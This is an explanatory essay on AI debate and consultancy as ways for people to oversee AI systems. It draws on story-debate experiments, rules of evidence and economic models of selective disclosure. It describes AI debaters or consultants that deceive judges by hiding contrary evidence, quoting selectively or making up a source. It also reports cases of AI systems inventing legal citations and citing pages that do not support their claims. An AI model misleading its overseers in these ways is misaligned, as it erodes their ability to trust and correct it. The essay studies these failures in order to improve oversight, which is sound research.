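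A judge can ask for the context that a quote leaves out. Participants in the experiments of Michael and colleagues learned to ask a consultant to extend particular quotes, or to quote from a part of the story that hadn't come up yet, even one chosen at random. They found that asking for evidence for the other answer might not work, because a dishonest consultant could reply that there was none. Asking for evidence against the other answer made that reply harder to give. In the map example, asking "What comes right after the guard finds the map?" would have been enough, but the judge would have had to suspect that the next lines mattered.

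### "Nowhere in the story"

One quote can prove that something is in a story, but proving that something is absent requires the whole story.

Debaters make such claims anyway. In one debate that Khan and colleagues reproduce, the question was whether the narrator regarded a con man named Gorb as a hero. A candidate argument for "no" claimed, "Nowhere does the narrator express admiration". It had just quoted the narrator saying that he "could appreciate his cleverness intellectually". That quote is arguably a small counterexample, and the judge could see it only because the debater had used it for another purpose.

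Software with access to the full text can prove that a word is absent, and this check would be easy to add to the tool. Proving that an idea is absent is harder, because an author can express admiration without using the word "admire". The lawyers who searched 40,000 documents and missed most of the relevant ones had the same difficulty.

The judge could also inspect some of the text at random. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of a conference organiser who is told that a model's schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule must meet J requirements and at least one fails, checking one at random finds a failure with probability at least 1/J, regardless of the model's assurances. A quote chosen by a debater offers no such guarantee, because the debater can always avoid quoting the bad entry.

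For a long text, though, the guarantee is weak. An average story in Michael and colleagues' experiment would fill about 111 passages of 250 characters. If only one of them contradicts the debater's claim, a judge who reads ten different passages at random has a 9% chance of finding it. The judge would have to read half the story to have an even chance, and half may not be enough if the contradiction emerges only when two distant passages are read together.

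An opponent who has read everything and wants to win is a much cheaper check. How much the opponent's silence proves depends on how good the opponent is at searching. Suppose the judge starts out thinking it equally likely that a counterexample exists and that none does, and that the opponent would find and quote an existing one with probability r. If the opponent produces nothing, the probability that none exists becomes

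1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

Suppose a judge starts out 50% sure of a claim, and the opponent would refute it with probability r if it were false and never if it were true. If the opponent doesn't refute it, the judge should be 83% sure when r is 0.8 and 67% sure when r is 0.5. When r is zero, the judge has learned nothing. The original debate proposal relies on r being close to one, so that a failure to refute a claim is good evidence for it. Michael and colleagues suggest that, in the worst case, judges could decide only when one side has positively proved its answer. This protects the judge from a weak opponent, but it means a true claim that something is absent can never win a debate.

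Nobody has measured r for claims of this kind. It was clearly below one in the story debates, since honest debaters sometimes missed important passages even though they had the whole text. A consultancy has no opponent, and Khan and colleagues noticed that when a consultant showed no contrary evidence, judges found it very hard to tell whether the consultant was honest and had none to show or was dishonest and hiding it.

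### Who can demand the rest in court

Courts also let people decide on excerpts, and their rules are mostly about who can get at the remainder.

Suppose the construction company had written to the lumberyard, "We will cancel the order if you can't deliver by Friday." At trial, the lumberyard's lawyer reads out only "We will cancel the order". Under Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the rule of completeness, the company can require the lawyer to introduce the rest immediately. The rule covers any other part, or any other statement, that "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time". The judge decides whether fairness requires it.

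A 2023 amendment extended the rule beyond written and recorded statements to cover unrecorded spoken ones. It also lets the opponent complete a statement even if the missing part would normally be inadmissible as hearsay. Before that, some courts let a party present a misleading part of a statement and then use the hearsay rule to keep out the rest.

The jury can't invoke Rule 106, so the rule depends on an opponent who knows what the rest of the quoted source contains. In a civil case, the opponent often knows this from discovery. The rule also lets the company have the rest introduced immediately, instead of waiting for its own turn to present evidence, by which time the jury may have become used to the misleading version.

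Some material is too bulky to read out in court. If the lumberyard's case rests on ten years of delivery records, Rule 1006 lets it offer a summary or chart instead. The lumberyard must make the originals or copies available to the other side at a reasonable time and place, and the court can order it to bring them to court. A 2024 amendment clarified that the summary is itself evidence, whether or not anyone has introduced the records behind it. Jurors may rely on a summary of records they never see because the other side had a fair chance to check it.

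Appeal judges are most like the judge in a debate, because they usually start from excerpts the parties selected. Under Rule 30 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, the side that appeals prepares an appendix with the important parts of the trial record. The other side can have more parts included, but it may have to pay for them in advance if the appealing side considers them unnecessary. But the judges can rely on parts of the record that neither side put in the appendix.

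| Excerpt | Who can demand or add more? | Can the decision-maker read the rest? |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a statement (Rule 106) | The opponent, if the judge agrees that fairness requires it | The jury sees only what the judge admits |
| Summary of bulky records (Rule 1006) | The other side can inspect the originals, and the court can order them produced | The jury usually can't |
| Appendix on appeal (Appellate Rule 30) | Both sides | Yes |
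| Verified quote in a hidden-source debate | The opponent, and the judge if the format allows questions | No |

In all three legal settings, the opponent can get the full text, and so can two debaters who share a story. But the debaters' version of completion is weaker. In Michael and colleagues' debates, an opponent who wanted to supply the missing half of a quote had to wait for its next turn and use some of its own 250 characters, and the judge might stop the debate first.

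Designers could easily fix this when the missing text is close to the quote. The opponent could have the right to extend any quote by a few sentences, with the extra text counted against the debater who cut it short, or the software could automatically show the sentences on either side of every quote. In the map example, two more sentences would have mentioned the buyer. Neither change would help when the missing evidence is forty pages away, and longer extracts would gradually give the judge the whole story, which these experiments try to avoid. Revealing the story matters less outside an experiment, where there is no need to keep it from the judge.

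### Invented cases and real citations

Checking can catch citations that AI systems made up, which lawyers have recently been submitting to courts. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York personal injury case against an airline, the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief that cited six nonexistent decisions generated by ChatGPT. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions and told the court. When the judge asked for copies, the plaintiff's side filed text that ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

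Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of such cases from around the world. It had several hundred by the end of 2025, most of them from that year. The database can't show how common the problem is, because it includes only cases a court noticed, and more courts now know to look. Some entries involve false quotations from real decisions, or real decisions that don't support what the lawyer claimed.

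A search of a legal database will expose an invented case, and software like Khan and colleagues' would expose an invented quotation. Neither check would catch a real case, accurately quoted, that a lawyer cites for something it didn't decide, so somebody has to read the case.

That last problem is common in AI systems' answers. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, asked people to check the citations in answers written by four AI search engines. About a quarter of the citations didn't support their sentence, and citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. Answers that people rated as more useful tended to have worse citations, so readers' impressions of an answer were a poor guide to the quality of its citations.

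*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that even when GPT-4o answered medical questions with web search, its sources failed to support about 30% of individual statements. Both studies tested systems that are now old, and newer ones may well do better. But in both, many links led to real pages that didn't support the claims, and checking that a page exists can't detect this.

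One advantage of a verified quote over a bare citation is that the judge can see the words next to the claim and decide whether they support it without opening a document. When Bob writes that the guard found the map and quotes "a map", a careful judge can spot the difference without help. But to learn why the difference matters, the judge needs someone who has read the two sentences that follow the quote in the document.

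## Can a judge infer what the parties have left out?

A judge who can't read past the end of a quote can still ask why the debater stopped there. If the debater had room for better evidence but quoted only one ambiguous line, that line may have been the best available. Since the early 1980s, economists have modeled this kind of inference when a party can hide evidence but can't forge it. Verified quotes put debaters in much the same position, so the models fit hidden-source debates fairly well.

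### When rivals reveal everything

Suppose a lumberyard has had its wood graded from 1 to 5, with 5 the best, and can show or withhold the certificate. A yard with grade 5 will show it. A buyer who understands this will assume that a yard that shows no certificate has grade 4 or worse, so a yard with grade 4 will show its certificate too. The same reasoning applies to grades 3 and 2, leaving only a yard with grade 1 with no reason to show its certificate. Economists call this unravelling.

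No competitor is needed here, but the buyer has to know that the certificate exists, know what the yard wants, and follow the reasoning to the end. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found that competition may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is this knowledgeable and sophisticated, and is not generally sufficient otherwise. However, the decision-maker needs less knowledge and sophistication when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

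Suppose a construction company sues a lumberyard over a loss that was really $40,000, and both sides hold all the invoices. If the judge is inclined to award $60,000, the lumberyard can produce invoices showing that the loss was smaller, and if the judge is inclined to award $20,000, the company can produce invoices showing that it was larger. Any wrong award hurts a party that can correct it, so the judge only has to read what the parties submit.

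The argument assumes that both parties know the relevant facts, can prove them, and gain more than they lose by doing so. It also assumes every mistake the judge might make hurts at least one party. This last assumption fails if both sides want to hide the same fact.

*Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) studies a manager who depends on interested advisers. It identifies a single arrangement that gives everyone the payoff they would get under complete information, resists collusion, and contains nothing unnecessary. In this arrangement, the manager consults advisers with opposed interests one after another, in public. An AI debate looks very much like this because its zero-sum reward sets the debaters against each other over the verdict, although two copies of one model might still share some aim that the reward doesn't cover.

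### Silence from a party that may have nothing

Unravelling stops early if the buyer doesn't know whether a certificate exists. Suppose half of all lumberyards never have their wood graded, the five grades are equally common among the rest, and ungraded wood has an average quality of 3. Yards with grades 3, 4 and 5 show their certificates. Yards with grades 1 and 2 don't, and the buyer can't tell them from the ungraded yards. The average quality of wood from yards that show no certificate is then about 2.6, so only yards with grades 1 and 2 gain by hiding theirs.

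Steven Shavell applied this reasoning to lawsuits in 1989. A court can't distinguish a litigant who stays silent to hide damaging evidence from one who has no evidence, so it can't assume that every silent litigant is hiding the worst. This is one reason to instruct a jury to assume the worst about destroyed evidence only after someone has shown that the evidence existed.

The model in *Strategic Argumentation* is even closer to a debate with verified quotes. An expert, who may or may not be biased, chooses which arguments to show a decision-maker, who can verify each argument but not how many there were. In every equilibrium of the model (a situation in which nobody gains by changing strategy), the biased expert exaggerates the case for the preferred option but doesn't hide all the arguments against it. Presumably an expert who presented nothing on the other side would look suspicious. If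 AI consultants behaved this way, a judge would be wrong to trust one merely because it had quoted a passage against its own answer.

When neither side produces evidence, the arbitrator in Hyun Song Shin's 1998 model can still learn from the silence if one party was more likely to have evidence. That party would have presented any favorable evidence, so its silence counts against it. Shin also found that the arbitrator makes better decisions after hearing both parties' cases than after investigating alone, even when the arbitrator's investigation is on average as informative as what either party knows.

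Real people don't seem to reason about silence as Shin's arbitrator does. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding*, studied cases in which the decisive facts never came out. Their decision-makers did not make the inferences Shin's model required. Those in an adversarial procedure were more inclined to split the disputed amount equally than those in an inquisitorial one, where the decision-maker leads the inquiry. An equal split is a natural choice for someone who thinks silence on both sides carries no information.

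People also understandably find the inference hard, because it depends on the rules. In Emons and Fluet's model, from *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, the parties can misrepresent evidence in their own favour at a cost. A party testifies when the evidence strongly favours it, and neither testifies when the evidence is close to what the arbiter expected. Silence from both sides then suggests that the evidence is unremarkable, not that the better-informed party has something to hide.

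### A weak item and a decisive one

*Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) gives a formula for how much a judge should discount evidence when better evidence may be missing. The formula covers the following example.

Suppose a judge thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false. There is always one weak item of evidence, which favours the claimant with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. With probability m there is also a decisive item, which settles whether the claim is true. The claimant has all the evidence that exists and can hide any of it. The judge sees only the weak item, and it favours the claimant.

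In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such disputes, 500 claims are true and 500 are false. The weak item favours the claimant in 400 of the true cases and 100 of the false ones. Let m be 0.5, and suppose first that the opponent has no access to the evidence.

In half of the 400 true cases, a decisive item exists and supports the claimant, who will certainly show it. That leaves 200 true cases in which the judge sees only the weak item. In half of the 100 false cases, a decisive item exists and would sink the claim, so the claimant hides it. In the other half there is nothing to hide. The judge sees only the weak item in all 100. The probability that the claim is true is therefore

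200 / (200 + 100) = 0.67.

If m is 0.9, a decisive item is missing in only a tenth of the 400 true cases, which leaves 40. All 100 false cases remain. The probability is now

40 / (40 + 100) = 0.29.

This is lower than the 0.5 the judge started with, even though the only evidence presented favours the claimant. It is lower because a claimant with a true claim would nearly always have had better evidence to present.

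Now suppose that the opponent also has all the evidence and would always produce a damaging decisive item. The false cases in which the claimant hides something then drop out, because the judge sees the hidden item. With m at 0.5, 200 true cases and 50 false ones remain. With m at 0.9, 40 true cases and 10 false ones remain. The probabilities are

200 / (200 + 50) = 0.80 and 40 / (40 + 10) = 0.80.

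So when the opponent is certain to reveal damaging evidence, the judge doesn't need to know m. The judge can take the weak item at face value and conclude 0.80, just as a judge who had never considered that anything might be missing would. In Milgrom and Roberts's argument, this is how opposed interests can make up for the judge's ignorance.

Opponents are not usually that reliable. If the opponent would find and produce a damaging item with probability r, the general formula is

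0.4(1 − m) / [0.5(1 − m) + 0.1m(1 − r)].

| Chance that the opponent produces a damaging decisive item (r) | Claim's probability if m = 0.5 | Claim's probability if m = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If an opponent misses one damaging item in five, the omissions matter little when decisive evidence is rare, but a lot when it is common. When m is 0.9, the judge should favour the claimant only if r is above two thirds.

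(Fluet and Lanzi themselves exclude values as high as 0.9. With these numbers their limit is 0.75, above which a claimant facing an opponent with no evidence would lose by showing only the weak item. The figures for 0.9 just apply Bayes' rule to a claimant who shows it anyway.)

Two debaters who share a source are much closer to the bottom row than a consultant is. But the story experiments probably had a high m, because Michael and colleagues chose questions that careful readers could answer from the story. They also avoided questions that a sentence or two could settle, so an honest debater might struggle to find the decisive evidence or fit it into a few quotes. A judge in such a debate should worry about even a modest chance that the opponent missed something. A judge in a consultancy should be very suspicious of a consultant who offers only weak evidence.

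### Facts that one party holds alone

In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000), Block and Parker, with Olga Vyborna and Libor Dušek, also tested whether more of the facts come out when the judge leads the questioning or when the parties do. They varied what the parties knew. In the private condition, one party knew the hidden facts and the other had no clue to them. In the correlated condition, the other party's own information gave it some idea of what its opponent was hiding.

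The party-led procedure revealed more when the information was correlated, because a party with some idea of what its opponent knows can work out what to ask for, and has a stronger motive to do so than the judge. When the facts were private, the judge-led procedure revealed more, since there is little benefit in leaving the questions to a party that doesn't know what to ask for.

A hidden-source debate resembles the correlated condition, except that the opponent has the entire source instead of a clue. That favours the party-led arrangement. Consultancy resembles the private condition, where these results suggest that the judge should lead. Judges in the consultancies of Michael and colleagues questioned the consultant, but in about half of the failures they couldn't get the key evidence. A judge who leads the inquiry has to think of the right questions, which is harder when the other party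 knows far more.

Debaters who search the web separately could end up in either condition. If one finds a document the other doesn't know about, that document stays private until the debater who found it quotes it. Giving each debater a log of the other's searches would move the debate towards the correlated condition, because even the title of an unopened document is a clue.

### Jurors who take selected evidence at face value

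The judge in the worked example reasoned perfectly, but jurors might take whatever they hear as a fair sample of the evidence. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, modelled a jury that does this and also starts out biased. Each side pays to produce statistical evidence and presents only part of it. The jury still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

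The two sides' selections can cancel out. For example, if the partisan law students in Lind and colleagues' study had all bought the same number of facts, the facts they passed on would have kept the true balance, even if each student had sent only those that favoured their own side.

Froeb and Kobayashi call their model idealised. The cancellation fails if only one side takes part, or if one side searches harder than the other, as happened with those students.

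The pixel game of Irving and colleagues tests the same idea on a small scale, with a machine as the judge. Their classifier made no allowance for the fact that two equally informed opponents had picked the pixels it was shown, but it still did better with those pixels than with random ones.

Selected evidence can also exaggerate whatever is unusual. A later paper, *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000), models an adversarial court that bases its estimate on the most favourable item from each side, and an inquisitorial court that averages a neutral sample. The parties know more than the neutral investigator but aren't neutral, and neither regime is always better.

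Suppose ten experts estimate the company's loss. Nine put it at $90,000 to $110,000, and one puts it at $300,000. A neutral investigator who averages all ten estimates will get about $120,000. In an adversarial trial, the company will call the expert who said $300,000, the lumberyard will call the one who said $90,000, and a court that splits the difference will award $195,000. The two extreme estimates are a better guide when neither is far from the rest.

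A debate over a long story has the same weakness when one debater quotes an atypical sentence. The honest debater can say the sentence is atypical, but would need many quotes to prove it.

### People who know they have heard one side

In *On the Evaluation of One-Sided Evidence* (1996), Lyle Brenner, Derek Koehler and Amos Tversky tested whether hearing from only one side makes people cautious, as it should. Participants read the background to a legal dispute and arguments from the lawyer for one side or the lawyers for both. They then predicted how jurors would decide.

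Participants who had read only one side's arguments leaned towards that side. They were more confident than those who had read both, though generally less accurate. Nobody had misled them about what was missing, and they could have guessed much of the other lawyer's case from the background. Asking them to consider the strength of the other side's arguments reduced the bias.

The higher confidence makes sense if people judge a case by its coherence, as the story model proposes, because one lawyer's account has fewer inconsistencies than two opposing accounts. It also means that nobody can tell from a judge's confidence that the evidence was one-sided. A designer of consultancies could use the same remedy by requiring the judge to write down the best case for the other answer before giving a probability. This might help less when the source is hidden, because someone who hasn't read a story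 has little basis for guessing the missing arguments, while a reader who knows the background to a legal dispute can guess at them.

Experiments on disclosure support the same conclusion. Jin, Luca and Martin gave one participant private information to reveal or withhold, and asked another to act on what was revealed. If the second participant were fully sceptical, the first would never gain by withholding, for the same reason that the grade 4 lumberyard shows its certificate. But the participants receiving the information were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been shown, unless they got repeated feedback. Their stated beliefs were also too trusting, so they were not simply failing to act on suspicions they had.

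The importance of feedback affects how we should read the AI debate results. Michael and colleagues told everyone the right answer after each session, and many of their judges took part repeatedly. Jin and colleagues' results suggest that such judges would learn to distrust omissions better than most people would. Jurors seldom find out whether they were right, and someone supervising an AI system on questions that nobody can check won't find out either. The 74% accuracy of judges in human consultancies may therefore overestimate how well people would do in practice, despite the harsh design.

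### Cross-examination without an answer

An opponent who doesn't have the missing evidence can still try to show that something is missing, for example by cross-examining the other side's witnesses in court. The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", but he warned that a lawyer can also use it to make the truth look false.

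Fluet and Lanzi model how it works. The evidence is the same as in the worked example, a weak item that may come with a decisive one. The plaintiff and the defendant each decide how hard to look for evidence. More effort costs more and makes success more likely, but never certain. If the plaintiff shows only a favourable weak item, a defendant who has found a decisive item that damages the plaintiff's case will produce it. If the defendant has not found one, the defendant's lawyer can cross-examine.

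Cross-examination in this model gives the arbitrator some indication of whether the plaintiff withheld anything, but no direct evidence about the dispute. A plaintiff with something to hide is more likely to stumble under questioning, but an honest one sometimes stumbles too.

The defendant's lawyer wants as many plaintiffs as possible to stumble, honest or not, but an arbitrator who knows that almost everyone stumbles will stop giving stumbles any weight. The lawyer therefore does best by asking questions just demanding enough that a stumble leaves the arbitrator exactly undecided, because an undecided arbitrator finds for the defendant. Half of the plaintiffs who stumble are then in the right. Cross-examination turns all of their wins into losses. Half of these verdicts are wrong either way, so the number of mistakes stays the same, but some now hurt plaintiffs instead of defendants.

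That calculation assumes the parties investigate as much as before, but both will now investigate less. The plaintiff has less to gain from finding evidence if an honest presentation may fail under questioning. The defendant can rely on cross-examination instead of looking for counter-evidence. The arbitrator therefore has less evidence, and accuracy falls.

Re-examination changes this by letting the plaintiff's own lawyer ask follow-up questions after the cross-examination, including those the opponent avoided because the answers might have cleared things up. The answers separate the stumbles that suggest concealment from those that don't. A cross-examiner who expects re-examination asks narrower questions. The outcome is then the same as if a neutral examiner had done the questioning, and for any given amount of evidence gathered by the parties, examination with this safeguard leads to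 fewer mistakes than no examination.

Fluet and Lanzi work out examples in which the claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, the weak item of evidence is right 70% of the time, and a decisive item exists half the time. They try two kinds of questioning, and with the second, signs of concealment are easier to produce than signs of honesty.

| Procedure | Plaintiff finds the evidence | Defendant finds the evidence | Honest plaintiff fails | Concealing plaintiff fails | Correct verdicts |
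|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examination | 86% | 50% | – | – | 76.8% |
| First kind, cross-examination only | 79% | 31% | 44% | 85% | 73.7% |
| First kind, with re-examination | 84% | 41% | 5% | 55% | 77.4% |
| Second kind, cross-examination only | 76% | 13% | 65% | 99% | 71.7% |
| Second kind, with re-examination | 83% | 38% | 19% | 65% | 76.0% |

An arbitrator who could see all the evidence directly would be right 85% of the time. Cross-examination alone catches the most plaintiffs who hide something, but it gives the worst verdicts because it also catches so many honest ones. Adding re-examination recovers most of the lost accuracy, but the second kind of questioning still leaves the court slightly worse off than no examination, because the plaintiff has less reason to investigate. Fluet and Lanzi therefore conclude that a court should either have no cross-examination or combine it with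 re-examination or something similar, such as questions from the judge.

All of this is theory, and the model's arbitrator reasons better than the people in Block and Parker's experiment. In the main version of the model, a defendant's lawyer who knows that the plaintiff has hidden nothing still tries to suggest that something is hidden. A referee pointed out that this would be unethical and possibly illegal, but Fluet and Lanzi report that their conclusions about the effects of examination still hold when the cross-examiner is honest.

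The loss of effort matters less when debaters receive a short story than when they have to search for evidence. The shifting of mistakes could affect both kinds of debate. Any debater can accuse an opponent of hiding something, and the accusation may persuade the judge whether or not it's true. The obvious precaution is to let the accused debater reply before the judge decides.

When debaters share a source, the judge can also apply a stricter rule and require a debater who alleges an omission to quote what was left out. In the model, the more likely the defendant is to have found any evidence the plaintiff left out, the less reason the judge has to suspect the plaintiff when the defendant presents none. By the same logic, the judge should give little credit to a debater who has read the whole story but alleges an omission without quoting it.

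### When the debate can reveal only a few facts

Even if both debaters know everything, the judge may be unable to see enough of it. Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey studied this limit in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019). In their simplest model, called feature debate, the world is a long list of features, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. The debaters know every feature and take turns truthfully revealing one at a time. The judge starts with correct beliefs about how likely each possible world is and updates them on the revealed features alone. Like Froeb and Kobayashi's jury, this judge doesn't consider why the debaters chose those features.

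Whether the truth wins depends heavily on the question. Suppose the lumberyard made ten deliveries, each as likely to be late as on time as far as the judge knows, and the honest debater has room to reveal six of them. If the question is whether any delivery was late, and one was, the honest debater reveals it and wins at once. If the question is whether all ten were on time, and they were, the honest debater can reveal only six punctual ones. The judge still considers each of the other four equally likely to have been late, and so gives the true answer a probability of

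(1/2)⁴ = 1/16, or about 6%.

Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side needs a much longer argument than the other. In this example, though, the opponent knew about all ten deliveries and needed to reveal only one late one to win. If a competent opponent revealed none, then almost certainly none were late. A judge who took this silence into account could be nearly certain of the right answer, instead of 94% sure of the wrong one.

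For other questions, noticing what the debaters leave out doesn't help the judge. Suppose the question is whether the number of late deliveries was odd. If even one delivery is unrevealed, the judge stays at 50%, however many others the debaters have revealed. Neither debater is hiding a damaging fact, because no single fact is damaging. A question about a story would be similar if its answer depended on a long chain of small details and no single passage gave it away.

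A dishonest debater can also reveal a true fact that looks damaging until several other facts explain it. If the debate ends before the honest debater has revealed those other facts, the judge is left with a wrong impression even though everything revealed was true. Longer debates reduce this problem when the explanation takes only a few facts. They help less against a debater who can build an argument so tangled that nobody can find the flaw in time.

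## Do more skilled advocates make the judge more accurate or less?

Skill helps an advocate build an argument so tangled that nobody can find its flaw, but it also helps the opponent find the flaw. Whether more skilled advocates make the judge more accurate therefore depends on which side gains more from skill. Courts provide some evidence on how much an advocate's skill matters.

### Defence lawyers assigned by chance

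If a famous lawyer's clients rarely go to prison, they may have had strong cases to begin with. Researchers can largely rule out this explanation where defendants are assigned lawyers at random.

In *The Luck of the Draw*, Abrams and Yoon (2007) studied felony cases that the public defender's office in Las Vegas had randomly assigned to its lawyers. Clients of a lawyer with ten years in the office spent 17% less time locked up, on average, than clients of a lawyer in her first year there. The lawyer's law school made no statistically detectable difference. Abrams and Yoon suspect that part of the variation in sentences came from how the lawyers bargained over guilty pleas.

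The effects can be larger in murder cases. In Philadelphia, one in five murder defendants too poor to hire a lawyer is randomly assigned a public defender, and the rest get court-appointed private lawyers. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, found that public defenders cut their clients' murder conviction rate by 19%, their chance of a life sentence by 62% and their expected time in prison by 24%. Shem-Tov, in *Make or Buy?*, compared co-defendants in the same San Francisco cases, who presumably faced much of the same evidence, and found that public defenders cut the chance of a prison sentence by 22%.

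So lawyers matter a good deal. This is compatible with the finding that verdicts mostly follow the evidence, because a better lawyer may get more evidence into the record.

But none of these studies shows whether better lawyers made the courts more accurate. In Philadelphia, chance determined which kind of lawyer a client got, so the two groups of clients were equally guilty on average. If the groups' results differ, some of those results are probably wrong, but the researchers can't tell which ones because they don't know who was guilty.

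Spencer's rough estimates for jury trials can illustrate the problem. Suppose that 72 of 100 defendants are guilty, and that juries convict 62 of them along with 7 of the 28 who are not. That makes 17 wrong verdicts, 10 acquittals and 7 convictions. Better defence lawyers then reduce the 69 convictions by 19%, to 56. At best, the 13 people who escape conviction include all 7 innocent ones, and the number of wrong verdicts falls from 17 to 16. At worst, all 13 are guilty, and it rises to 30. (Most people consider a wrongful conviction much worse than a wrongful acquittal, so the best case would be a bigger improvement than these totals suggest.)

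The Philadelphia results are even harder to interpret, because Anderson and Heaton found no difference in the total number of charges defendants were convicted of. Perhaps the public defenders often got their clients a conviction for something less serious rather than an acquittal.

### A better advocate on one side, or on both

These studies varied the defence lawyer but not the prosecutor, so they measure what happens when only one side gets better. In a debate between two copies of the same model, both sides improve together, which can affect the judge quite differently.

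Khan and colleagues rated their debaters with the Elo system used in chess, which makes the difference easy to calculate. If debater A has the rating E_A and debater B has the rating E_B, A should win a share of their debates equal to

1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400)).

A debater rated 200 points above its opponent should win about 76% of the time. Khan and colleagues rated each debater separately for arguing the right answer and the wrong one. When two copies of a debater meet, the judge is correct whenever the copy defending the right answer wins, so accuracy depends only on the difference between these two ratings. If the debater becomes more persuasive and both ratings rise by 300 points, the judge's accuracy stays the same.

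The next table applies the formula to invented ratings. The first column is the number of points a debater gains from having the right answer.

| Advantage of the right answer | Accuracy, equal debaters | Accuracy, honest side 200 points better | Accuracy, dishonest side 200 points better | Average of the two mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 76% | 24% | 50% |
| 200 | 76% | 91% | 50% | 70% |
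| 400 | 91% | 97% | 76% | 86% |

When the right answer is easier to defend, unequally skilled debaters make the judge less accurate on average, even if the better debater is equally likely to be on either side. This is a good reason to use two copies of one model. But improving both copies makes the judge more accurate only if the advantage in the first column grows as they improve.

### Debaters selected for persuasiveness

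Khan and colleagues tested how debaters' skill affects the judge's accuracy. They made debaters more persuasive in two ways, without training them. In the first, which they also used in their main test, GPT-4-Turbo chose among several versions of an argument without seeing the story. In the second, another model criticised a draft and the debater revised it. They applied these methods in different amounts to four language models to produce 20 debaters, which then competed in a tournament.

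A debater's win rate is how often the judge picks its answer. Some answers are easier to defend, so each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping sides the second time. Nobody needs to know the right answer to calculate a win rate, so developers could train debaters to win even on questions whose answers the developers can't check.

In the tournament, higher-rated debaters gained more from arguing for the right answer. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on a separate set of 400 questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters were higher-rated. This was also true of judge models that had played no part in selecting the arguments.

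In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that models already argue well for right answers, so selection mostly improves their arguments for wrong ones. But much of the decline follows from the design. Since the consultant has the wrong answer half the time, a judge who agrees 90% of the time can't be right more than 60% of the time, and as agreement nears 100%, accuracy nears 50%. In a debate, accuracy doesn't have to fall, because one side can win only if the other loses.

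The good result for debate also needs some qualification, because a high win rate can partly reflect the judge's weaknesses. The model judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse, and a debater's rating rose when Khan and colleagues let it write more, so they limited the length. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, point out that the link between skill and accuracy is unclear among the tournament's strongest debaters, which were at the level of GPT-4.

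### Why skill might favour the honest side

Kenton and colleagues made similar ratings in 2024 on their wider range of tasks. The weakest of their five debaters was Gemma 7B, and the strongest was Gemini Pro 1.5 choosing the best of four arguments. Each debater made only an opening argument, and Gemini Pro 1.5 judged.

All five debaters did better when they argued for the right answer. On the tasks with a hidden article, this advantage seemed to grow slightly with a debater's rating, and better debaters made the judge more accurate. On the text tasks where the judge saw everything, the advantage did not clearly grow with rating, and the judge's accuracy hardly changed. Kenton and colleagues suggest that debaters matter more to a judge who depends on them for information. Overall, they found a smaller and less consistent gain from better debaters than Khan and colleagues had.

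Verified quotes could explain why skill favours the honest side when the source is hidden. A story usually contains more support for the right answer than for the wrong one, so an honest debater gains more from searching well. A dishonest debater soon runs out of good quotes, however well it writes. Without any verification, this limit would disappear. Khan and colleagues warn that a dishonest debater could then make up a different story in which its answer is correct, and the judge could not tell. A more skilled writer would presumably make the false story more convincing.

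This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Khan and colleagues' test without quotes used debaters at only one skill level, so it can't show whether better debaters do more harm when nothing is verified. In Kenton and colleagues' tasks where the judge saw everything, the debaters had no article to quote, and the right answer still had an advantage. But that advantage may have come from the judge's ability to work on those questions alone. A proper test would vary the debaters' skill with and without verified quotes, using questions the judge can't answer alone.

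### Training debaters to win

Picking the best of 16 arguments from a model only yields an argument it might have produced anyway. Training changes the model, so over many debates it can learn tactics it would almost never have used before.

Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small model, to debate hidden stories from the same collection that Michael and colleagues used. They first trained it on transcripts of earlier debates. Then they had it debate itself, writing two speeches for the same side at each turn. They trained it to favour the kind of speech that worked better, as measured by the judge's confidence at the end of the debate, and never rewarded it for being right. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts and didn't change afterwards.

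On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters trained only on transcripts. Training consultants the same way made no difference to accuracy. After training, debaters quoted nearly twice as much, while consultants quoted 70% less, though the drop was barely significant. The debaters that won most often with the original judge also did so with GPT-4o, an untrained judge (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so they may have been learning what appealed to one particular judge.

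Arnesen and colleagues also tried to find out why debate worked better than consultancy. The table gives the judge's average accuracy across all stages of training.

| What the judge gets | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, who argues for one answer | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side also sees and can answer the other's speeches | 77% |

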